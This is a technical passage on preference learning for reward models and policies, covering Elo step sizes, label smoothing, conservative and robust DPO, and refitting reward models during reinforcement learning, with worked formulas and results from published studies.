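V = (1 − h/2)² · V + h², so V = h / (1 − h/4).

V is only slightly larger than h. In log-odds units, then, the variance of the gap is roughly the step itself.

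| K at scale 400 | h | Typical false gap, in points | Win probability it implies | Comparisons for old errors to fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 42 | 56% | 35 |
| 16 (ERRL's ratio) | 0.092 | 53 | 58% | 22 |
| 32 | 0.184 | 76 | 61% | 11 |
| 50 | 0.288 | 97 | 64% | 7 |
| 100 | 0.576 | 142 | 69% | 3.5 |

The typical false gap is one standard deviation, and the small-gap approximation is rough in the bottom row. Szczecinski finds the same pattern for Elo in general, with the settled variance proportional to K and the convergence time inversely proportional to it. Halving the typical error therefore means dividing K by four, and ratings then take four times as many comparisons to correct.

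More data does not help once a rating has settled. The best possible estimate from n comparisons of two equal items has a variance of about 4/n. With a fixed step, the gap is therefore never more accurate than an estimate from 4/h comparisons, or about 22 at K = 32. Comparisons after the 22nd mostly replace old information. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves more generally that with a fixed K, the ratings approach a stationary distribution exponentially fast, but this distribution shrinks to a single point only as K goes to zero. For any positive K, every set of ratings remains possible, however wrong it is.

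Steps can also be too small for ratings to converge on the available data. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's national football teams and found that the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not converged.

Leftover noise in the ratings does more harm in a reward than in a league table, because policy training reinforces the highest-rated responses. If eight equally good responses have ratings that have settled with K = 32, each rating has a standard deviation of about 53 points, and the highest is typically about 75 points above the average by luck alone. GRPO's rescaling does not remove this noise, so the lucky response gets as large an advantage as a truly better response would get in a group whose responses differ in quality.

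For the same reason, a gap between noisy ratings overstates the difference in quality. Szczecinski recommends one scale for updating the ratings and another, adjusted for the noise, for predicting results. Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System*, fitted a curve to 4.6 million online games of Ludo and found that each rating point raised the log-odds of winning by 0.0046, less than the 0.0058 that the Elo formula predicts. Among simulated players with fixed strategies, the increase was 0.0056. Noisy ratings would produce such a shortfall, though human inconsistency probably contributed.

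### Steps that shrink, and ratings that average

A fixed K makes sense in chess because players improve and decline, which makes old results less relevant. A recorded response never changes, so if the judge's standards hold steady, every comparison of it stays relevant and the step should shrink as comparisons accumulate. In the example of two equal items, a step of h = 2/n at the nth comparison makes the gap a plain average of all the results, with the optimal variance of 4/n. The first few steps would be very large, so it makes sense to cap h.

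Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, used a gentler schedule. In log-odds units, they contrast the customary fixed steps of about 0.06 to 0.23 with

h_t = √( aN / (t + b) ),

where N is the number of players, t is the number of games so far, and a and b are constants chosen to keep the step from being too large early on or too small later. With a = 1 and b = 0, the step falls to 0.1 once the average player has played 200 games. The slower decay suits data that no fixed set of ratings describes well. A standard theorem on online gradient descent guarantees that, with steps of this form, Elo's average prediction loss exceeds that of the best fixed ratings by at most a constant times √(N/T) after T games, even if players change or the Bradley-Terry model is wrong.

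That second condition matters in practice because Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight sets of real results, including human votes between language models, and rejected it on all eight. Elo still predicted results better than more flexible models on most of the datasets with few games per player. This is encouraging for preference training, where most items get only a handful of comparisons, but the guarantee is weak there. If every response takes part in ten comparisons, N/T stays at 0.2 however much data accumulates, because the number of responses grows in proportion to the number of comparisons.

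Averaging the ratings over time also reduces the noise, without changing K. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves that, for a suitable step, time-averaged ratings concentrate around the true ones if the average leaves out an initial period. In the two-item example, the gap averaged over n further comparisons has a variance of about 4/n, almost regardless of h. At K = 32, averaging over 400 comparisons cuts the typical false gap from 76 points to 17. A practitioner could therefore use a fairly large K to correct early mistakes quickly and train the policy on the averaged ratings.

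Both devices assume that the thing being rated stays the same. If the items are successive versions of a policy, or if the judge's criteria drift, a step that shrinks towards zero will eventually become too small to track the changes. ERRL is an intermediate case. Its trajectories are fixed, but the network's score for a time step also depends on what the policy does afterwards, which changes during training.

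### How much K matters in experiments

Chess federations often give new players a large K and experienced players a smaller one. Maitra and colleagues looked for the best schedule of this sort by comparing how well the resulting ratings predicted Ludo games, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. A schedule with K = 60 for a player's first five games, 30 for the next five and 16 afterwards scored 0.554. Halving all three values gave the same score, and a constant K of 30 gave 0.548. All twelve combinations they tried scored from 0.548 to 0.554.

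The choice of K hardly mattered in Maitra and colleagues' Ludo study, probably because luck decides so many games and because they refitted the link between rating gaps and results for each schedule, which corrects any error of scale. They held the Elo scale constant on the grounds that it affects only the spread of the ratings, which is true if K changes in proportion to the scale. If K is fixed, changing the scale changes h, as it does in ERRL.

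Two studies of language-model agents measured how K affects task performance. Both used ratings to guide a search while the language model's weights stayed frozen, so their results are evidence about ratings, not about the stability of policy training.

Ye, Cong and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Decision-Making Agent with Learning Internal Utility Judgment*, built RaDAgent, which tries different sequences of decisions and asks a language model to compare them. It then uses Elo ratings to choose where to search next. On 100 Game of 24 arithmetic puzzles, RaDAgent solved 34% with K = 10, 48% with K = 50 and 43% with K = 100. Ye and colleagues attribute this pattern to slow convergence at small K and overshooting at large K. Their scale is equivalent to η = 400, so these values of K correspond to rows of the table above. At K = 10, errors take about 35 comparisons to fade, and generating only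 20 sequences per puzzle leaves little time for that. The evidence against K = 100 is much weaker, because the paper's main results give 43% for the default K of 50, the same as for K = 100 in the comparison, and with 100 puzzles the sampling error on each figure is about 5 points.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) used Elo ratings to choose which version of an agent's prompt to modify next. It tested K = 16, 32, 64 and 128 on six tasks, with three random seeds each, and found no clear trend. Scores usually varied more between seeds than between values of K. On the fact-checking task HoVer, 32 and 64 both beat 16 and 128 for every seed, scoring 56 to 64 against 42 to 54. This may be chance, since the test set had 50 examples and the other five tasks showed nothing similar.

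Together with the derivation, these results suggest choosing K based on how many comparisons each item will get. If that number is much smaller than 2/h, the ratings will barely move from their starting values. Changing K by a factor of about two from a reasonable value seems to matter less than changing the random seed.

### Scaling the step by confidence

In the same agent study, Liu, Wang and colleagues also varied the step from one round to the next. Their Soft Elo method multiplies a K of 32 by a confidence weight between 0 and 1, which is the average probability that the agent gave to the words of its previous response. For agents whose word probabilities are unavailable, they use a constant K of 64.

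It makes sense to take smaller steps when the evidence is doubtful, but this weight reflects how sure the agent was of its own wording, not how sure the judge was of each verdict. The same value applies to all twelve verdicts in a round, whether the judge found a pair easy or nearly tied. Soft Elo also showed no clear advantage over the constant step. Across 20 combinations of model and task, it scored higher in 11, lower in 7 and the same in 2. The base steps also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of confidence.

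Glicko, an extension of Elo, instead scales the step by the uncertainty of the rating. Fenner and colleagues explain that a rating should move a lot after a game when it is based on little evidence, and less as it becomes well established. Each item's step therefore shrinks on its own schedule, which suits preference training because new responses arrive all the time. But the gain was small in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. Glicko predicted better than Elo with a shrinking step on six of the eight datasets, but never lowered the average loss by more than 0.007 (random guessing has a loss of 0.693).

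### Errors that no step size removes

The choice of which items to compare can bias the ratings, no matter how small the step is. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, in which player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and is at least as strong against everyone else, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time, while player 2 plays only the strongest player and a middling one. Even with unlimited data and a vanishing step, player 3's rating ends up at 4.60 in log-odds units, far above player 2's 0.89. In preference training, the policy and the sampling rule determine the pairings, so a response that is compared only with weak ones can earn an inflated reward. If opponents are drawn uniformly at random, the final ratings rank the items by their average win rates.

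Inconsistent judges cause a different error. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare every pair in sets of four answers, and found that 5% to 9% of sets contained a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No ratings can fit all the verdicts in a cycle, and the Elo ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. If A, B and C start at 0 and K is 32, processing the three verdicts in that order leaves A at −1.5, B at 0.7 and C at 0.8. If these three answers are the whole group, GRPO's scaling turns these tiny gaps into advantages of about −1.4, 0.7 and 0.7. A gets a heavy penalty even though each answer won once and lost once. In a larger group with real differences in quality, the distortion would be much smaller.

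Ratings still worked reasonably well as rewards in that study, which trained language models on the verdicts of an AI judge. Liu, Zhang and colleagues computed Elo ratings with K = 32 within each group of responses and normalised them. Training on these rewards raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 49.1 to 52.0. Their own method, which discards the verdicts that conflict with the best overall ordering and rewards each response by its remaining wins minus losses, reached 52.9. Its lead over Elo on Arena-Hard was within the reported uncertainty of about one point, but its average lead across seven measures was clearer.

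When a judge compares every pair in a small group, the step size K may be unnecessary. Eight responses make only 28 pairs, and a program can fit the Bradley-Terry ratings to all of them at once, so the order of the comparisons no longer matters. But the fit still needs some way to keep the rating finite for any response that wins all seven of its comparisons.

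## Smoothing the labels of noisy comparisons

When an option wins every comparison, its estimated rating grows without limit. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) that this does the most harm when the option has been compared very few times. Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, option 1 beats option 3 with probability 73%, so there is a 27% chance that their only comparison favors option 3.

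The thousand comparisons accurately estimate the reward gap between options 1 and 2, but the single comparison doesn't limit the gap between options 1 and 3. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the estimated reward of option 1 minus that of option 3 goes to plus infinity with probability 73% and to minus infinity with probability 27%. In the second case, option 3 has the highest estimated reward, and a policy that maximizes this estimate will always choose it.

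With more rare options, an error of this kind becomes almost certain. If each of ten options worth 0 is compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%. Options in language-model datasets are usually rare, though a neural reward model is somewhat less prone to this error because it generalises between similar responses.

Stopping early also helps. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal ratings, each option's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the example, option 1 then scores about 460 and option 3 scores 1, even if the single verdict was wrong. But this score favours options that judges compared often. An option with 60 wins in 100 comparisons scores 20, while one that won all 10 of its comparisons scores only 10.

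### Iterative Data Smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy changes the labels during training. Each comparison of A with B has a label y, which starts at 1 if A won and 0 if B won. Every epoch then has two steps:

1. Model step: θ ← θ − α · ∇ loss, using the current labels.
2. Label step: y ← (1 − λ) · y + λ · σ(r_A − r_B).

The label step moves each label part of the way towards the model's prediction. With λ = 0.7, a label of 1 becomes 0.86 if the model gives A an 80% chance of winning. If the model gives A only a 20% chance, the label becomes 0.44, so it slightly favours B.

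The result depends on whether the model learns from the labels faster than the labels soften. If a pair makes up a share s of the data, the model learns about it at a rate of roughly α · s, while its labels soften at rate λ. The model therefore fits the verdicts on a common pair before the labels have moved much, but a rare pair's labels drift towards the model's initial prediction of 50% before the model has learned anything from them.

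With one rating per option and small steps, the ratings follow the same path as they would with hard labels and *weight decay*, which shrinks every rating by a share λ at each step. Both steps of the method are proportional to the same errors, the differences between labels and predictions, so adding up the steps shows that softening the labels changes each rating's update by exactly −λ times that rating. Weight decay has little effect on rating gaps backed by many comparisons. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared ratings, a single win gives a gap of about 0.7 instead of infinity, while 73 wins in 100 give 0.97 instead of 0.99.

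Zhu and colleagues tested Iterative Data Smoothing on 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, with α = 0.01 and λ = 0.001. Ordinary fitting overfitted the comparisons and led the policy to a bad option. So did a "pessimistic" variant that lowers the reward of rarely compared options, because no finite deduction can offset an infinite reward. Iterative Data Smoothing led the policy to the best option even with a very weak KL penalty. The experiment used a single random seed and did not compare the method with weight decay, which by the argument above should do equally well.

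The neural-network experiment used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, relabeled by a 6-billion-parameter reward model that served as the true reward. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two epochs of ordinary training, but their test loss kept falling when they were trained with smoothed labels. When PPO trained a small policy on the ordinary reward models, the true reward declined within a few thousand steps, whereas it kept rising when PPO used the reward models trained with smoothed labels.

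These experiments set λ to 0.7, although the theory calls for labels that barely change during training. After one epoch at 0.7, the labels are mostly the model's own predictions, so later epochs largely repeat what the model learned in the first. After each epoch, the program went back to the best checkpoint, which also limits overfitting.

### Training for more than one epoch

The advice to train a reward model for a single epoch dates to 2022, when InstructGPT's developers saw the test loss rise after the first epoch. Zhu and colleagues reproduced the effect, but on models that are small by current standards.

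More recent evidence comes from DPO, which uses the same kind of loss. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran DPO for three epochs on a 2.8-billion-parameter model and measured how much each comparison contributed to the gradient. A small share of the comparisons increasingly dominated the updates, while accuracy on held-out comparisons stagnated or fell. Held-out loss is a better guide to when to stop than a fixed number of epochs. Later epochs may still be useful for finding mislabelled comparisons. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found that after one epoch, 17% to 42% of the labels their method flagged as wrong were wrong, and after two epochs, 24% to 50% were.

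### Conservative and robust DPO

Smoothing can also use a fixed amount for every comparison. Write Δ for the policy's log-probability margin over the reference:

Δ = log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

In this notation DPO's loss is −log σ(βΔ), and each pair pushes the margin up with weight σ(−βΔ), which never reaches zero.

Now suppose that each label has the same chance ε of being reversed. *Conservative DPO*, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, trains on both possible verdicts in proportion to their chances:

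loss = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ).

The first term pushes the margin up with weight (1 − ε) · σ(−βΔ), and the second pushes it down with weight ε · σ(βΔ). The net weight is σ(−βΔ) − ε, which is zero when

βΔ = ln((1 − ε)/ε).

For ε = 0.1 this is ln 9, or about 2.2, so with β = 0.1 the margin stops growing at Δ = 22. A margin already above that shrinks during training. The same formula smooths the labels of a separate reward model, with r_chosen − r_rejected in place of βΔ.

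*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) points out that conservative DPO is biased. If judges truly prefer A 90% of the time and 20% of the labels then flip at random, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers the target further, to 64%, whereas an accurate correction would raise it back to 90%.

Their *robust DPO* subtracts the loss for the opposite verdict instead of adding it:

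loss = [ (1 − ε) · L(recorded verdict) − ε · L(opposite verdict) ] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. The recorded verdict is correct with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. On average, the loss for the correct verdict therefore has a coefficient of [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1. The loss for the wrong verdict has a coefficient of [ε(1 − ε) − ε(1 − ε)]/(1 − 2ε) = 0. Random flips thus leave the average loss unchanged.

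Robust DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−βΔ) + ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1 this weight never falls below 0.125, so every pair's gradient keeps acting to increase its margin, however large the margin is. If judges compare the same pair many times, the minority verdicts contribute gradients in the opposite direction and the margin converges. But most datasets have only one verdict per pair, so the loss for each of those pairs has no minimum. Only the learning rate, the length of training and the parameters shared with other pairs limit the margin. The proof that robust DPO works assumes bounded parameters.

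There is also a direct approach, which is to maximise the exact probability of the recorded label, (1 − ε) · σ(βΔ) + ε · σ(−βΔ). This table compares the weights at ε = 0.1:

| βΔ | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (policy strongly disagrees) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 4 (policy strongly agrees) | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

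Robust DPO and the exact probability both reduce the weight of one reversed label on an obvious pair from that of about 55 correct labels to that of about 8. Robust DPO does this by increasing the weight of the correct labels, and the exact probability does it by giving the reversed label almost no weight. Conservative DPO doesn't help, because it reduces the margin on correct pairs that have a margin of 4, so those pairs can't offset the reversed label. These ratios probably matter more than the absolute weights, since Adam cancels most of the overall scale.

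### How the uniform corrections performed

In the cleanest test, Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings, and flipped 0% to 30% of the labels at random. They gave both conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. They then used a separate reward model to compare each policy's responses with those of a DPO policy trained on the original labels.

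| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% |

Conservative DPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO at every flip rate, even though its ε matched the flip rate exactly. The experiment used β = 0.01, so with ε = 0.1 smoothing limited the margin to Δ = 220. Smoothing may therefore have prevented little overfitting while still biasing the targets.

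Conservative DPO often does worse than plain DPO even without added noise. In *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026), it lost in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained models with β = 0.1 on safety comparisons and compared their responses with the preferred ones in the dataset. The responses of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 69% of the time after plain DPO, 59% after conservative DPO and 82% after robust DPO.

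The main evidence for smoothing in DPO comes from Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They made label flips depend on the content of the responses and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on two datasets at five flip rates. Conservative DPO had a higher win rate than plain DPO in nine of the ten cases. The difference was largest on HH_Golden, where plain DPO had a win rate of 30% and conservative DPO 62% when 20% of the labels were flipped. The chosen and rejected responses in that dataset come from clearly different distributions, so DPO can easily drive the margins very high. Limiting the margin is probably most useful in such cases.

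Robust DPO gave mixed results in the same study. On HH_Golden it beat plain DPO at every flip rate above zero, but on UltraFeedback it had a lower win rate than plain DPO at all five flip rates. At 40% flips it ranked only 48% of clean UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Its derivation assumes that flips are independent of content, which was not true in this study.

Smoothing may work better when training a separate reward model than in DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task where a model wrote positive film reviews, and scored the results from 0 to 1. With PPO, smoothing the reward model's labels raised the average score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the robust correction raised it to 0.94. With DPO on the same task, smoothing lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.83, while robust DPO reached 0.99. This is one small task with an unusually high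 flip rate, so it only weakly supports treating the two settings differently.

### Soft labels

Some datasets record how strongly judges agreed. If seven of ten judges prefer A, the label can be 0.7 instead of 1. Conservative DPO can use this number in place of 1 − ε, which gives each pair its own target.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) uses the soft label p as a step size, multiplying βΔ by 2p − 1 inside the DPO loss. At the start of training, a label of 0.95 leaves the gradient almost unchanged, 0.7 reduces it to 40%, and 0.5 removes it. With a label of 0.5, conservative DPO instead pulls the probability ratio of the two responses back to its value in the reference model.

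An experiment with 100 possible actions shows the difference. Many of the training examples clustered around a low-reward action. Conservative DPO matched the recorded preferences accurately, but the most likely action under its policy had a low reward. Plain DPO and the geometric method exaggerated the preferences and moved more probability to good actions. An accurate reward estimate can therefore give a worse policy when the reference gives bad responses high probability and the system always picks the most likely response. A smaller β would also have moved the policy further from the reference, so this result isn't a general argument against accurate soft labels.

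### Correcting individual comparisons

A single ε treats an obvious mistake and an obviously correct label alike. Several newer methods estimate the reliability of each comparison.

Xu and colleagues use the exact-probability loss with a separate ε for each pair. They predict ε with a small logistic regression on features such as response length, and alternate between training this model and training the policy. If the predicted ε exceeds 0.5, the loss trains the policy to prefer the response labeled as worse. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the method ranked 71% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 52% for DPO and 54% for conservative DPO. But the flips also came from a logistic model of similar features, so the noise suited the method, and human mistakes may not follow such a pattern.

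The other methods look for labels that conflict with the partly trained policy. Cho and colleagues' PLC-DPO standardises each margin against a running average and uses the result to weigh whether the label is correct, the label is reversed, or the responses are tied. In a test on 80 prompts, with 30% of training labels flipped, PLC-DPO won 62% of comparisons against DPO trained on clean labels, while robust DPO won 27%. With so few prompts, each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points, but the gap is much larger.

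Luo and colleagues' method, RW-DPO, leaves a pair at full weight unless the policy clearly contradicts its label. In that case it lowers the weight, and under some settings it reverses the label. In the Qwen experiment, RW-DPO's win rate was 53% to 55% at every flip rate, and PLC-DPO's was 54%. Both did better on data with flipped labels than plain DPO did on clean data.

It is unclear whether RW-DPO and PLC-DPO succeeded by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flips, and at least half its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO gave about 11% of its total weight to reversed labels, but the flipped pairs received no more than their proportional share of that weight. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels were flipped. They may work mainly by limiting the influence of high-loss pairs, whether or not those pairs are mislabelled.

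*CompassDPO* supports the same conclusion. Its method mixes some reversed loss into the pairs that the policy most contradicts after the first 30% of training, and partly caps the largest losses in each batch throughout. When Liu, Yang and colleagues tested the two parts separately, capping the losses helped more than mixing in reversed loss. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the full method's win rate fell from 60% with no flipped labels to 55% with 30% flipped. Plain DPO's fell from 44% to 42%, so most of the full method's advantage was already present without added noise.

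All these methods can reinforce the policy's own mistakes, because once the policy has learned something false, they treat the labels that could correct it as likely errors. Starting the corrections after a warm-up period reduces this risk. Without one, *CompassDPO* could do worse than plain DPO, and PLC-DPO's average win rate on four benchmarks dropped from 59% to 49%.

Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true reward gap d is known, and a label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the best possible guess about whether it was reversed is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). That is 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4. For close pairs, one label is therefore not enough to tell reliably, and the only real remedy is to ask more judges.

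*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies deliberate sabotage, which none of the random-flip experiments covers. The attackers choose which labels to flip to steer the policy towards a target. The proposed defence removes or gives less weight to the K pairs with the greatest influence on training. Because a few well-chosen flips can do more harm than many random ones, a measured flip rate is a poor guide to this danger.

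### Choosing ε

The next table shows the effect of each value of ε. The third column gives the gap that a model learns with smoothing when judges choose A 60% of the time, which is a weak but real preference. The last column gives Chowdhury and colleagues' estimate that robust DPO needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels.

| ε | Largest βΔ with smoothing | Gap learned from a 60% preference | Data needed by robust DPO |
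|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0.41 | 1× |
| 0.05 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 1.2× |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 1.6× |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.24 | 2.8× |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 6.3× |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 25× |

Setting ε too high in conservative DPO erases weak preferences first. At ε = 0.4, a 60% preference has a target of only 52%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% given the random errors in a finite dataset. Learning also slows, because the gradient weight of a new pair falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − ε. Adam compensates for much of this slowdown, but it does not move the targets back away from 50%.

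In robust DPO, a high ε exaggerates preferences. If A wins 95% of its comparisons with B and ε is 0.1, the corrected target is (0.95 − 0.1)/0.8, or 106%. No finite margin can reach this, so the margin keeps growing throughout training. The minimum weight on a comparison also rises with ε, from 0.125 at ε = 0.1 to 2 at ε = 0.4, which is twice the maximum in plain DPO. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with clean labels, the relative error of the estimated preferences was 0.16 for plain DPO and 0.45 for robust DPO with a positive ε.

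The best way to estimate ε is to have a second judge label a sample of the comparisons. If both judges err independently at rate ε, they agree on a share

a = (1 − ε)² + ε², so ε = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

Agreement of 82% between judges gives ε = 0.1. Estimating ε from agreement tends to overestimate the rate of random mistakes, because judges also disagree about responses that are nearly equal, and the Bradley-Terry model already allows for that. If judges split 70 to 30 on every pair because their tastes differ, the formula gives ε = 0.3 although nobody made a mistake. It is better to estimate ε from pairs with a clear answer, for instance by measuring how often the original label contradicts a unanimous panel. Neither method detects errors that all the judges share.

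Published values of ε are mostly small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as the range for most real annotation noise. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for robust DPO on the helpful-and-harmless data, and 0.1 worked best. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one judgement in ten is random, which amounts to ε = 0.05 because a random judgement is wrong half the time.

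For a reward model, a reasonable starting range for ε is 0.05 to 0.1. For DPO, the evidence against uniform smoothing is strong enough that a practitioner should always include a run with ε = 0, and try robust DPO at 0.05 or 0.1 if flips seem random. Held-out comparisons can help choose between the runs even if their labels are noisy. Random flips at rate ε turn a true accuracy of x into a measured accuracy of ε + (1 − 2ε)x, so the better model still scores higher on a large enough sample. The final choice should also depend on the quality of each policy's responses, because a policy trained with conservative DPO can match the recorded preferences well and still produce worse text.

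## Refitting the reward while the policy is learning

Label smoothing makes a reward model less sensitive to bad labels, but it can't help with behaviour that no judge has compared. The policy produces more of this behaviour as it improves, so many training programs keep collecting comparisons and refitting the reward model. As a result, the policy learns from a reward that keeps changing.

### A moving target

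A refit can change a behaviour's reward even if no judge has changed their opinion of it, because new comparisons add new noise and two fits with identical predictions can have different zero points.

Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk in long episodes, with a discount factor of 0.99, and a refit adds 0.1 to the reward of every time step. This doesn't make any action better relative to the others, but it raises the discounted sum of future rewards by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, while the value estimate still predicts the old sum. Until the estimate adjusts, every action seems to do better than expected, and the policy gradient reinforces whatever the policy does, as it does when a baseline is too low. Standardising the advantages in each batch cancels a constant shift, but not the uneven errors that remain while the value estimate adjusts faster in some situations than in others.

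Stored experience causes a second problem. PPO uses each batch for a few gradient steps and discards it, so old rewards soon disappear. *Off-policy* algorithms such as soft actor-critic keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly, so they need far fewer interactions with the environment. Each step is stored with the reward it received at the time. Say the first reward model gave a slow walk 0.5 per step, and the next one gives 0.2 to a slow walk and 0.3 to a fast one. The buffer then holds old slow steps marked 0.5 and new fast steps marked 0.3, so the policy learns to walk slowly although the current reward model scores the fast walk higher.

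Only the rewards go out of date in this way. Comparisons between clips don't depend on any reward model, so old ones remain valid as long as the judge's standards don't change.

### The 2017 recipe

Because the reward would keep changing, Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods, using A2C for Atari games and TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, for simulated robots. The only default setting they changed was TRPO's bonus for random behaviour. TRPO relies on its limit on each update to keep the policy exploring, and they warned that this may not be enough when the reward changes.

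They also made the reward steadier by training three reward models, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, then normalising each one separately and averaging the results. If the three models' errors were independent, averaging would cut the typical error to 1/√3, or about 58%, of a single model's. The real reduction is smaller because the models share many comparisons, including mislabelled ones.

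Normalisation kept the spread of the rewards at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Without it, reward gaps, and with them the policy's steps, could grow as fitting continues. Late in training, however, if all the behaviour has become nearly equal in quality, dividing by a very small spread turns noise into large rewards.

To limit overfitting, they held out about 37% of the data for each model and adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This rule is worth copying when the dataset grows during training, because a penalty that suits 500 comparisons will probably be too strong for 5,000.

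For Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 comparisons came from an untrained policy. The reward model trained on them for 200 epochs before policy training began, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy". After that, the rate of new comparisons fell to about half its initial value by 5 million frames and to a third by 10 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones carried enough weight.

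Christiano and colleagues then tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, and the results were poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the game, and the policy maximised that part. Refitting has a drawback, however. On the robot tasks, runs with 700 comparisons and continual refitting were less stable than runs with the true reward, though they nearly matched their average performance.

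### Relabelling past experience

Policy-gradient methods avoid stale rewards by throwing experience away, which is wasteful. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, used soft actor-critic instead and removed the stale rewards directly. Their method repeats four steps:

1. A judge compares pairs of clips from the replay buffer.
2. The program refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
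3. The new reward model rescores every step in the buffer.
4. Soft actor-critic trains on the rescored buffer until the next session.

Before the first comparison, the policy also spends a while exploring without any task reward, so that the judge's first clips show varied behaviour.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on a four-legged walking task, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs per variant. Relabelling greatly improved performance, and exploring beforehand improved it further. The ablation covers only one task, but there is little reason to doubt the result, because without relabelling the algorithm trains on outdated rewards from earlier versions of its reward model.

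On three locomotion tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 comparisons matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. A PPO version of the 2017 method did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. All these comparisons came from scripted judges that made no errors.

### Judges who make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with six simulated judges. One was perfect, one reversed 10% of its verdicts, and one chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of the other three, one skipped pairs in which neither clip was good, one declared ties, and one gave more weight to the end of a clip. PEBBLE beat the PPO version on most tasks, but both often did badly with the two judges that gave wrong answers. Softening the labels by 0.05 helped only slightly in a test on a two-legged walker.

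In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues later ran the same judges with different numbers of comparisons. The table gives their results for the four-legged robot. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward. Scores are averaged over all of training, so they also reflect how fast the policy learned.

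| Comparisons | PEBBLE, perfect judge | PEBBLE, 10% reversed | PPO version, perfect judge | PPO version, 10% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.89 |

Using forty times as many comparisons raised PEBBLE's score from 0.38 to 0.94 with a perfect judge, but only from 0.40 to 0.55 when 10% of verdicts were reversed. Adding comparisons to each refit did little to overcome the wrong labels. This may be because the program chose pairs on which its three reward models disagreed, and a mislabelled pair can keep them disagreeing.

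The PPO version's score fell much less when the judge made mistakes. Soft actor-critic may exploit errors in the reward more thoroughly because it trains repeatedly on the same experience. But scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.15 to 0.3, and the result doesn't show that PPO is better in general. On a task where a robot arm presses a button, the PPO version scored about 0.2 or less with every judge, far below PEBBLE.

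### How much the reward moves between refits

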